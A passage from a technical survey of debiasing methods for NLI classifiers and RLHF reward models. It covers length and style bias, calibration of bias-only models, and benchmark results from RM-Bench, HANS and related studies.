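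Product of experts failed on Dependent by overcorrecting. When the second token showed that the first was random, the bias-only model still pushed the combined prediction towards the label that the first token stood for, so the main model learned to push the other way. The bias-only model was removed at test time, but the main model still pushed against that label, giving it an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give 33%. Learned-mixin gave it 34.5%. It had set g(x) to almost exactly zero when the first token was random, and to about 1.9 otherwise.

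### Confidence regularization

Reweighting and product of experts both reduce what the main model can learn from examples that fit the shortcut, although those examples may have other things to teach. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, keep every example at full weight and change its label instead. They first train a "teacher", a model with the same architecture as the main model, in the ordinary way. They then soften the teacher's probabilities t_k according to β, the bias-only model's probability for the correct label:

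s_k = t_k^(1 − β) / Σ_j t_j^(1 − β)

When β is near 0, the teacher's prediction barely changes. As β approaches 1, all labels become equally likely. The main model trains on these softened labels, so its gradient for label k is p_k − s_k. Examples that are easy for the bias-only model still produce a gradient, but it pushes the main model towards an uncertain answer. The method has no strength setting to tune, which helps when there is no suitable validation data.

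A weakness is that the teacher, which supplies the targets, has itself learned the shortcut. If the teacher is confidently wrong about an exception to the shortcut, the bias-only model is probably wrong too. In that case β is low, and the main model is trained on the teacher's mistake almost unchanged.

### When the bias-only model is overconfident

All these formulas use the bias-only model's probabilities, not just its choice of label. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8. Neural classifiers are often poorly calibrated, and *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied how this affects debiasing.

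With product of experts, a main model that fits the training data perfectly predicts probabilities proportional to P(label | input) / b. Reweighting by dividing each example's loss by b_y gives the same result. Any error in b therefore carries over into the main model. Xiong and colleagues prove, for two balanced labels, that once the calibration error passes a threshold, the debiased model agrees with the correct rule less often as the error grows. The threshold is lower when the correct answers are less certain.

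They then added a calibration step between the two stages of the recipe and tried two methods. Temperature scaling divides the bias-only model's raw scores by a single fitted number, while Dirichlet calibration fits a more flexible correction. They tested both on fact verification, in which a model judges whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim. The bias-only model saw only the claim. Dirichlet calibration cut its calibration error from 7.1 to 1.7, while temperature scaling cut it only to 6.2. On a test set without the claim bias, accuracy was 56.5% with no debiasing and 62.0% with product of experts alone. Adding temperature scaling to product of experts raised accuracy to 63.3%, and adding Dirichlet calibration instead raised it to 65.9%.

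Results for NLI were mostly similar, but calibration did not help learned-mixin on HANS. The theory does not cover learned-mixin, because g(x) can rescale the bias-only model's prediction regardless of calibration. Xiong and colleagues also found inconsistent gains in image classification, and suggest this is because people disagree less about whether a picture shows a bird than about whether a sentence is neutral. If so, calibration should matter even more for preference data, where annotators disagree more than in NLI.

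### The formulas for preference pairs

A preference pair has two possible outcomes, which simplifies the formulas. Let Δr be the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. Let Δb be the same difference for a bias-only reward model that sees, say, only the length of each response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their probabilities for the actual choice are σ(Δr) and σ(Δb). Product of experts multiplies these and rescales:

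σ(Δr)σ(Δb) / [σ(Δr)σ(Δb) + σ(−Δr)σ(−Δb)] = σ(Δr + Δb)

The two sides are equal because σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z. The loss is therefore −log σ(Δr + Δb), which is the logistic regression loss with a fixed offset Δb for each pair. Its gradient with respect to Δr has size 1 − σ(Δr + Δb), compared with 1 − σ(Δr) in ordinary training.

Suppose length alone predicts that the longer response wins with a probability of 0.8. Then Δb is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 if the longer response won and −1.39 if the shorter one did. At the start of training, when Δr = 0, a pair has a gradient weight of 0.2 if the longer response won and 0.8 if the shorter one did. If the longer response wins in 80 of 100 such pairs, the total weight towards length is 80 × 0.2 = 16 and the total against it is 20 × 0.8 = 16. The two cancel, so these pairs don't push the reward model to favour longer or shorter responses. Without debiasing, every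 pair would have a weight of 0.5, and the totals would be 40 towards length and 10 against it.

Real length effects are usually weaker. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used test data in which the chosen response was longer in 58% of pairs. A bias-only model whose only input was which response was longer would have an offset of just 0.32.

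Reweighting by 1 − b has the same ideal solution as product of experts when there are only two outcomes. If people choose the longer response with probability P and the bias-only model gives it probability b, a reward model that fits perfectly under either method gives the longer response a lead of

log[P/(1 − P)] − log[b/(1 − b)]

When P and b are both 0.8, the lead is zero. Debiased focal loss multiplies the second term by γ. With γ = 2, the lead becomes −1.39, so the reward model would favor the shorter response as strongly as people favored the longer one. Developers who reuse γ = 2 from NLI can expect it to overcorrect.

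The Excluder problem disappears with pairs, because a cue that rules out one of two outcomes also identifies the other. But both methods still need exceptions to the bias, such as pairs where the shorter response wins. If the longer response won every time, the weights would shrink to zero, and no reweighting could separate length from quality.

The Dependent problem is likely to be common. Suppose the longer response wins 95% of the time when the prompt asks for an essay and 65% of the time for other prompts, with equal numbers of each. A length-only model would predict the average, 80%, for both, which is an offset of 1.39 in log-odds. If the responses differ only in length, the reward model would learn to score the longer one 1.56 higher on essays and 0.77 lower on other prompts. It would then penalize length on prompts where people mildly prefer it. The counterpart of learned-mixin is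 σ(Δr + g(x)Δb), where g is computed from the prompt x so that swapping the two responses does not change it. This version would have the same loophole that made the entropy penalty necessary.

Poor calibration also leads to overcorrection. If the longer response is chosen with probability 0.8 but an overconfident bias-only model predicts 0.9, the log-odds offset is 2.20 instead of 1.39. The reward model would then give a 31% chance of winning to the longer of two responses that differ only in length.

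Confidence regularization raises the teacher's two probabilities to the power 1 − β, which multiplies the gap between its scores by 1 − β. If the teacher gives the chosen response a probability of 0.9, the gap is 2.20. With β = 0.8, the gap shrinks to 0.44 and the target probability falls to about 0.61, close to a tie. Because 1 − β is never negative, the softened targets never reverse the teacher's ranking of a training pair. The method can make the reward model less confident that a longer response is better, but any change in ranking has to come from how the reward model generalizes across pairs.

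Product of experts also keeps its independence assumption, which here means that, among pairs with the same outcome, the difference in length is unrelated to every other difference in quality. This is doubtful because a longer answer often covers more of the question. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (Weon and Kang, 2026) shows the risk in a related technique, which predicts a model's score from surface features and subtracts the prediction after training.

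The first test used a small public reward model on programming problems, where comments can be changed without changing the code. The model preferred a correct solution without comments to a faulty one with comments 50.7% of the time, and a correct solution with comments to a faulty one without them 61.5% of the time. Subtraction cut the gap between these figures from 10.8 to 3.7 points, and the model's preference for correct code barely changed. The results were worse on ordinary question-answering and inference data, where surface features and correctness are hard to separate. In every setting where subtraction helped on examples whose surface features pointed to the wrong answer, it reduced overall agreement with the labels. Training with an offset may behave differently, but it also depends on separating bias from quality.

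Shen and colleagues applied product-of-experts to length bias in reward models in 2023. Zhao and colleagues instead use a small network to predict the reward model's own scores from length. They first train an ordinary reward model, then alternate between fitting the small network to the current scores and training the reward model on preferences while penalizing any correlation between its scores and the network's output. The fitted curve rose steeply for short responses, flattened for longer ones and sometimes dipped at the end, so an offset proportional to length would fit poorly. Debiasing raised accuracy on pairs where the shorter response was preferred and lowered it on the others, with a slight loss overall. The method has the advantage of targeting whatever length bias the reward model has acquired, which can be stronger than the bias in the labels. But it also penalizes correlation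 with length that reflects quality.

### Reweighting pairs by their measured effect

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) describes a method that needs no bias-only model. It defines the bias by its effect on a benchmark, RM-Bench, and then estimates how much each training pair contributes to it. The incorrect response has the more elaborate style in RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, and the correct response does in its Easy ones. The styles match in Normal comparisons. A reward model that favors elaborate style therefore does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

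The team trained a reward model on 74,508 public preference pairs, with the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as its backbone. They then took 400 samples of slightly different weights near the trained model's, using gradient descent with added noise, and recorded the losses of these variants on training pairs and on the benchmark. From these they estimated each pair's susceptibility:

susceptibility = −covariance(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

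If variants that do well on a given pair also tend to do well on Hard, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative, so giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.

Next, the researchers chose a target: raise the loss on Easy by 2 units, and lower it by 1 on Normal and 2 on Hard. A matrix calculation, the pseudo-inverse, finds the smallest set of weight changes s_j that would produce this shift if effects simply added up. The weight of pair j is

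ρ_j = 1 + α s_j

where α sets the strength. Unlike 1 − b, these weights can exceed one or fall below zero. For the 5.3% of pairs with negative weights, the team swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the size of the weight. They call this a heuristic. Swapping a pair multiplies its gradient by −e^f, where f is the current score gap, so a pair with a gap of three points pushes about 20 times as hard as the theory prescribes.

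Finally, they trained a new reward model on the reweighted pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The last row uses a finer target, with separate goals for five kinds of prompt, such as chat, code and math.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, three goals | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
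| Reweighted, fifteen goals | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three goals, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard, fell by 14.0 on Easy, and changed little on Normal. The reward model relied less on style but was no better at recognizing correct answers. The effect was strongest in chat, where Easy and Hard accuracy both ended at about 66%. On code, Hard accuracy stayed at 29%.

The three-goal version also did much worse on RM-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response is to answer these prompts, and Easy accuracy on them fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a refusal at most half its length. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and the method had swapped the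 labels of 27% of them. When the team reset their weights to 1 and retrained, the loss shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard remained. This is an example of the independence problem in real preference data, because the longer responses in these pairs were preferred for answering the question, but a correction aimed at style discounted the pairs anyway.

Of the surface features, length correlated most strongly with the weights, but only at −0.23. Among pairs of similar length, formatting had almost no relation to the weights. The researchers also tried weights based on length alone, scaled to match their own. The resulting reward model overcorrected, scoring 46.3% on Easy and 72.0% on Hard, and lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2. As they point out, this was a single run at one strength, so a well-tuned length correction might do much better. They did not compare their method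 with product of experts.

The weights also raised Hard accuracy for other sizes of Gemma 2, by 16.0 points with two billion parameters and 13.6 points with 27 billion. They raised it by 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which is from a different model family. Reusing the weights avoids re-estimating the susceptibilities, which took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips.

Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, so the gain on Hard partly reflects fitting to the test. RewardBench 2 is a weaker check than it appears, because they consulted it when choosing the target and the strength. The changes were also far too large to justify assuming that effects add up, and they describe the method's success at this strength as an empirical finding. Better data can achieve much more. They cite an eight-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2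 series, trained on a large curated collection of preference pairs, that scores 86.5% on Hard and 97.0% on Easy.

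## Does debiasing cost accuracy on the original data?

In the NLI experiments of 2019 and 2020, debiasing usually lowered in-distribution accuracy, often by only a point or two but sometimes by much more. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because a cue that predicts labels in the training data also predicts them in test data collected the same way. The rest is a real loss of ability, and the two are hard to tell apart.

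### The price in inference and question answering

Clark and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI with their word-overlap classifier as the bias-only model, then tested it on HANS, where always answering "entailment" scores 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training method | HANS | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 62.4 | 84.2 |
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 83.5 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 83.0 |
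| Learned-mixin | 64.0 | 84.3 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 66.2 | 84.0 |

Reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 6.8 points and lowered it on MultiNLI by 0.7. Learned-mixin without the penalty didn't lower MultiNLI accuracy, but it raised HANS accuracy only a little. The tradeoff was worse for an older recurrent network, where product of experts raised HANS accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered MultiNLI accuracy by 2.1. BERT's results varied a lot between runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

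The losses were larger on SQuAD, where the bias-only model favored sentences that shared words with the question. The challenge set, AddSent, added a distracting sentence to each passage. Learned-mixin with the penalty raised F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers, from 42.5 to 51.8 on AddSent but lowered it from 80.6 to 75.9 on ordinary SQuAD. Product of experts scored 47.2 on AddSent and 78.6 on ordinary SQuAD. These figures come from a pre-BERT network, and the team tuned the penalty on the test data.

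One of Clark and colleagues' artificial datasets shows how much of such a loss is unavoidable. In the Indicator data, an added token matched the correct label 80% of the time. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 86.5% on test data with the same informative token. A model trained with random tokens, which don't help predict the label, scored 78.9%. The token therefore added about 7.6 points, which any successful debiasing method will lose. Learned-mixin with the penalty scored 77.7%, so only just over 1 point of its loss reflects poorer learning of the task. Real datasets have no version with the cue randomized, so researchers can't split the loss this way.

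### Confidence regularization and its limits

Utama and colleagues designed confidence regularization to avoid the trade-off, and it did so on HANS. BERT's accuracy, averaged over five runs, rose from 61.1% to 69.1% on HANS and stayed at 84.3% on MultiNLI. Product of experts reached a similar 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MultiNLI test set.

Training BERT on the teacher's predictions without softening them still raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%, so some of the gain did not depend on identifying the bias. The method was also less effective against the hypothesis-only bias. On the hard subset of MultiNLI, it raised accuracy from 76.8% to 78.3%, while product of experts reached 79.8%.

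It did much worse on Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. The matching challenge set, PAWS, contains pairs that share most of their words but are usually not duplicates. The table gives percent accuracy for each kind of pair.

| Training method | Quora, duplicates | Quora, others | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
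| Learned-mixin with penalty | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

Confidence regularization lost 3.4 points of accuracy on Quora duplicates and still got four out of five PAWS non-duplicates wrong. The other methods corrected far more of these errors but lost 8 to 11 points on Quora duplicates and over 25 on PAWS duplicates.

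Utama and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Word-overlap features alone could solve almost 80% of the Quora pairs. The bias-only model was right with confidence above 0.8 on 53% of all Quora pairs, compared with 12% of MultiNLI pairs. Most of the softened labels were therefore close to even, and the main model learned little from them except to make low-confidence predictions. Adding 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data helped, and confidence regularization then scored 77.1% on the remaining PAWS pairs, compared with 71.6% for ordinary training on the same data.

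### Why down-weighted examples stop teaching

Clark and colleagues point out that their methods effectively shrink the training set, because the main model learns little from examples that the bias-only model already predicts. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. For examples with weights w, the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. Suppose a cue predicts the label correctly in 80 of 100 pairs, and the bias-only model gives the cue's prediction a probability of 0.8. The 80 pairs that fit the cue get a weight of 0.2, and the 20 exceptions get 0.8. The weights add up to 32 and their squares to 16, so the effective sample size is 32²/16 = 64 pairs, or 64% of the data.

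Discounting the predictions of a calibrated bias-only model that is right with probability p leaves an effective sample of 4p(1 − p) times the original size. When p is 95%, 19% of the sample remains. Length is a much weaker cue in preference data. According to earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite, annotators chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets, which would leave an effective sample of 93% to 99%. Correcting for length alone should therefore waste little data. A bias-only model that also used formatting and the writer's identity would predict more of the labels, so discounting its predictions would shrink the effective sample further.

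The formula is only a guide, because product of experts changes the weights as training proceeds. It also doesn't account for what the down-weighted examples contain. A pair that fits the shortcut may be the best example of something else, such as a synonym or a step in an argument. Utama and colleagues found that most of the drop in a product-of-experts model's MultiNLI accuracy was on examples that the bias-only model could solve. Annealing, which gradually returns training to the ordinary loss, is one attempt to recover what the model could learn from the down-weighted examples.

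Noisy labels are a further problem for debiasing, and they matter more for preference data. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 80 of 100 pairs, and annotators mislabel 10% of pairs at random. They will choose the shorter response in 26 pairs, 8 of them wrongly, and the longer response in 74 pairs, 2 of them wrongly. Reweighting with a calibrated length-only model then raises the mislabeled pairs' share of the total weight from 10% to about 17%.

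Utama and colleagues also tried adding the bias-only model back at test time. The combined model regained BERT's original accuracy on MultiNLI, but it did as badly on HANS as before debiasing. This happened because product of experts trains the two models' combined prediction to match the labels, so together they behave roughly like a model trained the ordinary way and use the shortcut too.

A developer who wants to predict which response annotators will choose could likewise add the length-only model's score difference back to the reward model's, giving Δr + Δb. The sum would be a poor choice for training a policy because it rewards length again.

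### The three splits of RM-Bench

RM-Bench makes it easier to tell whether a reward model lost accuracy because it stopped using a cue or because it got worse at judging responses. The table shows how Liu and colleagues divide the benchmark's nine comparisons per prompt into the Easy, Normal and Hard splits.

| Correct response | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed with Markdown |
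|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

For chat, the team had GPT-4o write correct answers and then got it to insert factual errors, which people checked. For math and code, they sampled several answers and used known solutions or software tests to find a right one and a wrong one. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown from each response to make the detailed version, and summarized that to make the concise one. The contrast in style is much greater for chat than for code. Correct chat answers average 40 tokens in the concise version and 351 in the detailed one, while correct code answers average 503 and 628.

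A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three splits. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading 2024 model, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Debiasing should lower the Easy score and raise the Hard score, so a fall on Easy is not harmful in itself. A fall on Normal is a better sign of damage, because style doesn't help the model there. If the Easy score falls below the Normal score, the model has probably started to favor plain responses.

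### What reward models lose

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) debiases trained reward models without retraining them. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same wording, one formatted in Markdown and the other not. The researchers picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored a response.

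Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy fell from 88.1% to 83.0% on Easy and from 74.2% to 73.1% on Normal, and rose from 46.2% to 53.5% on Hard. The drop of about one point on Normal is similar to the drop from product of experts on MultiNLI. Much of the gap between Easy and Hard remained, perhaps because the method targets Markdown and the benchmark also varies length.

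Cruder edits were much more harmful. When Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations, the Skywork model's Hard accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, but its Normal accuracy fell from 74.9% to 54.0%, barely above chance, and its Easy accuracy fell to 20.8%. The edit reversed the style preference and destroyed most of the model's ability to judge content, but someone who looked only at Hard accuracy would have seen a large improvement.

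Other recent work allows a wider comparison. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested three corrections on two small reward models, GRM and FsfairX:

- A length penalty subtracts 0.001 points per character.
- Local regression estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the estimated effect.
- Neuron editing, their own method, finds the neurons most correlated with length and four other surface features, and fixes their activations at typical values.

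In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead change the training. A small classifier uses the reward model's internal representations to predict which response is longer, and a penalty discourages representations that allow this. A second version adds a similar penalty for sycophancy, in this case the phrase "Yes, you are right", which the team had inserted into the training data.

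The table gives changes in percentage points. The last column shows results on RewardBench, whose pairs are not controlled for style, or, where marked, on its successor.

| Source and method | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, average of six models | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 | – |
| Li and colleagues, length | −0.4 | −0.4 | +4.4 | – |
| Li and colleagues, length and sycophancy | −1.1 | +2.3 | +7.0 | – |
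| Shinoda and colleagues, length penalty, GRM | −2.7 | +0.1 | +5.6 | +0.2 |
| Shinoda and colleagues, length penalty, FsfairX | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 | +3.0 |
| Shinoda and colleagues, local regression, GRM | −17.2 | −1.3 | +21.3 | −0.3 |
| Shinoda and colleagues, local regression, FsfairX | −28.8 | −1.6 | +30.3 | +3.4 |
| Shinoda and colleagues, neuron editing, GRM | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 | +0.2 |
| Shinoda and colleagues, neuron editing, FsfairX | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
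| Wang and colleagues, three-goal reweighting | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 (RewardBench 2) |

Normal accuracy never fell by more than 1.6 points, even where Easy and Hard accuracy changed by 30 points. On this evidence, debiased reward models lose no more accuracy on content than BERT lost on MultiNLI, and sometimes lose none.

Shinoda and colleagues present neuron editing as a way to avoid the trade-off, but it removed little bias. The gap between Easy and Hard narrowed by 2.4 points for GRM and widened slightly for FsfairX. Local regression almost closed the gap for GRM, which ended at 69.5% on Easy and 67.0% on Hard. It overcorrected FsfairX, which ended at 59.6% on Easy and 80.1% on Hard. Yet FsfairX had its largest gain on RewardBench with local regression, so a good score on ordinary pairs does not rule out a new bias towards plain or short answers.

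An average over subjects can also hide a loss. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Normal accuracy fell by only 1.5 points overall, but on harmless prompts that sound dangerous it fell from 92.2% to 75.4%. Style can't explain that loss, since both responses in a Normal comparison have the same style. The reward model had become worse at preferring an answer over an unnecessary refusal.

### When the labels carry the bias

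RM-Bench has correct answers, whereas held-out human preferences only record what annotators chose. If length swayed the annotators of the training data, it probably swayed those of the test data too, and a reward model that ignores length will agree with them less often. Suppose the responses in a quarter of the test pairs are equally good apart from their length, and annotators chose the longer one in 58% of these pairs. A reward model that slightly favors length agrees with them on 58% of these pairs, and one that ignores length agrees on 50%. The second model's overall accuracy is therefore two points lower, although it judges content just as well. This could explain the slight overall loss that Zhao and colleagues found after removing length bias.

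The drop in accuracy could also be a real loss if annotators chose the longer answers because they were more informative. The labels would be the same if annotators had preferred length itself.

The size of the loss depends on how well length predicts the labels in the test set. On the RewardBench pairs where the better response was shorter, the length penalty raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1%. Where the better response was longer, accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.5%. The original overall score of 86.7% is about midway between the two original scores, which suggests that the longer response is better in about half the pairs. Favoring length brings no advantage on such a benchmark, so removing the preference raised the overall score. On preference data where annotators usually chose the longer response, the same correction could have lowered accuracy.

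A length preference doesn't have to come from a surplus of long chosen responses either. In the Skywork data that Li and colleagues used for another experiment, chosen examples averaged 623 tokens and rejected ones 707, including the prompt. A reward model trained on them in the ordinary way still tended to score longer responses higher on RM-Bench. The correlation between length and score was 0.53, and debiasing reduced it to 0.47. A few very long rejected responses could distort the average lengths, but if the labels really don't favor length, removing the preference should reduce agreement with annotators only slightly.

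Curating data against one bias can create the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some reward models trained on data curated against verbosity prefer concise wrong answers to correct ones. Held-out data curated in the same way might not reveal this fault, because a preference for brevity could raise accuracy on that data.

Researchers can compare the reward model's accuracy before and after debiasing, both on held-out pairs of nearly equal length and on pairs whose lengths differ. If accuracy falls only on the pairs whose lengths differ, the model has probably stopped using length as a cue but can still rank answers by content. This comparison doesn't show whether annotators had good reason to prefer the longer answers.

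Some evidence suggests that RM-Bench predicts a reward model's usefulness better than RewardBench does. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models' scores on each benchmark with the results of policies trained on those models on math, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, but with so few reward models, neither was statistically significant.

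## Do the gains reach beyond the targeted bias?

Debiasing an NLI model against one cue usually raised its accuracy on the challenge set for that cue but left results on other tests about the same or slightly worse. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) debiased BERT against three biases in turn and tested every resulting model on every challenge set.

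### A cross-test of three biases

The researchers reused Clark and colleagues' bias-only model for word overlap. For hypothesis-only cues, they trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, and it labeled 60.4% of a MultiNLI development set correctly. Their length classifier used only the lengths of the two sentences and reached 41.3% accuracy, 6.1 points better than always guessing the most common label. They applied both reweighting and product of experts to each bias.

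The table gives accuracy in percent for models trained on MultiNLI. "SNLI hard" is the subset that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier misclassified. "Surface patterns" contains MultiNLI examples whose labels go against the patterns in their wording. "Antonyms" tests whether a model detects opposites in nearly identical sentences. "Other datasets" averages scores over four general inference datasets. The last three rows combine all three corrections.

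| Bias and method | HANS | SNLI hard | Surface patterns | Antonyms | Other datasets | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 63.8 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 85.6 | 58.0 | 83.5 |
| Overlap, reweighting | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.6 | 87.0 | 56.8 | 84.2 |
| Overlap, product of experts | 71.0 | 71.4 | 70.1 | 87.8 | 56.6 | 82.8 |
| Hypothesis-only, reweighting | 65.7 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 86.0 | 57.5 | 84.3 |
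| Hypothesis-only, product of experts | 63.8 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 85.0 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| Length, reweighting | 56.9 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 85.7 | 57.9 | 80.3 |
| Length, product of experts | 59.5 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 85.5 | 57.5 | 80.9 |
| All three, weights multiplied | 54.6 | 71.9 | 71.7 | 86.8 | 57.1 | 84.0 |
| All three, one product of experts | 61.5 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 88.4 | 55.9 | 81.2 |
| All three, ensemble of reweighted models | 72.5 | 72.6 | 73.9 | 87.7 | 58.1 | 84.5 |

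Debiasing against word overlap with a product of experts helped only on tests where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer. Accuracy rose by 7.2 points on HANS and also improved on antonyms, where the sentences share most of their words. It fell by 3.8 points on surface patterns and by an average of 1.4 points on other datasets.

The other two corrections barely achieved their own aims. Correcting for hypothesis-only cues changed scores on SNLI hard by 0.4 points, up or down. Reweighting against length gained 0.4 points on a test with mismatched sentence lengths, but lost 6.9 on HANS and 3.2 on MultiNLI. Losses that large are odd, because a bias-only model this weak should give most examples similar weights and leave training almost unchanged. Something other than the length correction may have contributed.

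Combining the bias-only models in training did worse on HANS than training without debiasing. Double counting is a likely reason, because a hypothesis-only model can also use the hypothesis's length. The same thing can easily happen with preference pairs. Suppose the longer response wins 80% of the time, and two bias-only models both learn this. Each adds 1.39 to the log-odds, and the total of 2.77 implies a probability of 94%. A reward model that fits the data perfectly would then give the longer of two otherwise equal responses only a 20% chance of winning. A single bias-only model given all the cues together could avoid this, but Liu and colleagues did not try one.

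Their ensemble of three separately reweighted models scored 72.5% on HANS, higher than any of its members, and matched or beat ordinary BERT in every column of the table. But ensembles often outperform single models anyway, and the comparison doesn't include an ensemble of three ordinary BERTs, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from debiasing.

### Pairs with little overlap

HANS contains only hypotheses made up entirely of words from the premise. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) also examined pairs with less word overlap. A model that treats high overlap as a sign of entailment may treat low overlap as a sign of non-entailment. For example, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", although the sentences have no words in common.

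The researchers fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and sorted the SNLI pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent for part of the range of overlap.

| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | Entailed pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 |
| 40% to just under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 |
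| Above zero but under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 |

The strong bias towards entailment appears only when every word overlaps, while the reverse bias, towards non-entailment when few words overlap, covers a much wider range of overlap. Rajaee and colleagues tried three remedies: training for longer, extra training on examples that a simple model never learned or soon forgot, and product of experts with a very small BERT as the bias-only model. All three helped on non-entailed pairs with full overlap. On entailed pairs with little overlap, they did about as well as ordinary training or worse.

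Some of these errors may come from the difficulty of the examples more than from a shortcut. To recognize that "youthful human beings" are "young people", a model needs vocabulary that a high-overlap pair doesn't test. The result also doesn't rule out correcting the bias at both high and low overlap. The study did not include a bias-only model built from overlap features. Such a model would predict "not entailed" when overlap is low, so product of experts would give more weight to low-overlap pairs that are entailed.

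One result does point to a wider benefit. Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 56.9% to 71.6% on WANLI, a dataset generated by GPT-3 and filtered by people, which was not designed around word overlap. Part of the gain could come from the model answering "entailment" less often in general, which helps on any test where most pairs are not entailed.

Length bias in reward models also involves two errors, overrating very long answers and underrating very short ones. A correction may fix the first without fixing the second, so developers need to test for both.

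### The cue remains in the representations

A model can stop acting on a cue and still represent it internally. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, measured this with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of an example from a trained model's internal representation of it. One such property was whether every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

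Accuracy alone is a poor measure, because a probe with enough training data may learn the property by itself. The researchers therefore measured how briefly the probe could encode the correct answers:

compression = bits needed when guessing evenly / bits needed with the probe

A compression of 1 means that the representation doesn't help predict the property, and higher values mean that the property is easier to extract from the representation. For word overlap in MultiNLI, compression was 1.9 for BERT before fine-tuning, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and between 3.6 and 4.9 for eight debiased versions. With debiased focal loss, raising the strength γ from 1 to 4 made overlap steadily easier to extract. Methods that improved HANS accuracy more also tended to raise compression more, though the correlation for overlap was only 0.36 across the eight versions.

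The pattern had exceptions on SNLI, where confidence regularization and one version of debiased focal loss improved HANS accuracy while making overlap slightly harder to extract from the model.

A plausible explanation is that a model has to recognize high overlap to rely on it less. Mendelson and Belinkov point out that the extra information need not be harmful, and a probe can't show whether the model uses what it detects. But a debiased model still encodes the cue, so it might quickly relearn the shortcut if developers later fine-tune it on data with the same artifact, although this study did not test that.

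### Switching to a hidden cue

Real datasets contain cues that nobody has identified, so it is hard to tell what a debiased model uses instead of the targeted cue. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six datasets in which they controlled every cue. In each, the label depended on a real task, and they added two independent cues that also predicted it. They debiased BERT against one cue and treated the other as hidden.

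In the hardest task, Factorization, the model receives two lists of numbers and must decide whether the first five numbers in either list add up to a multiple of 7, 11 or 13. The targeted cue is the presence of a particular number, and the hidden cue is a match between the two lists near the end.

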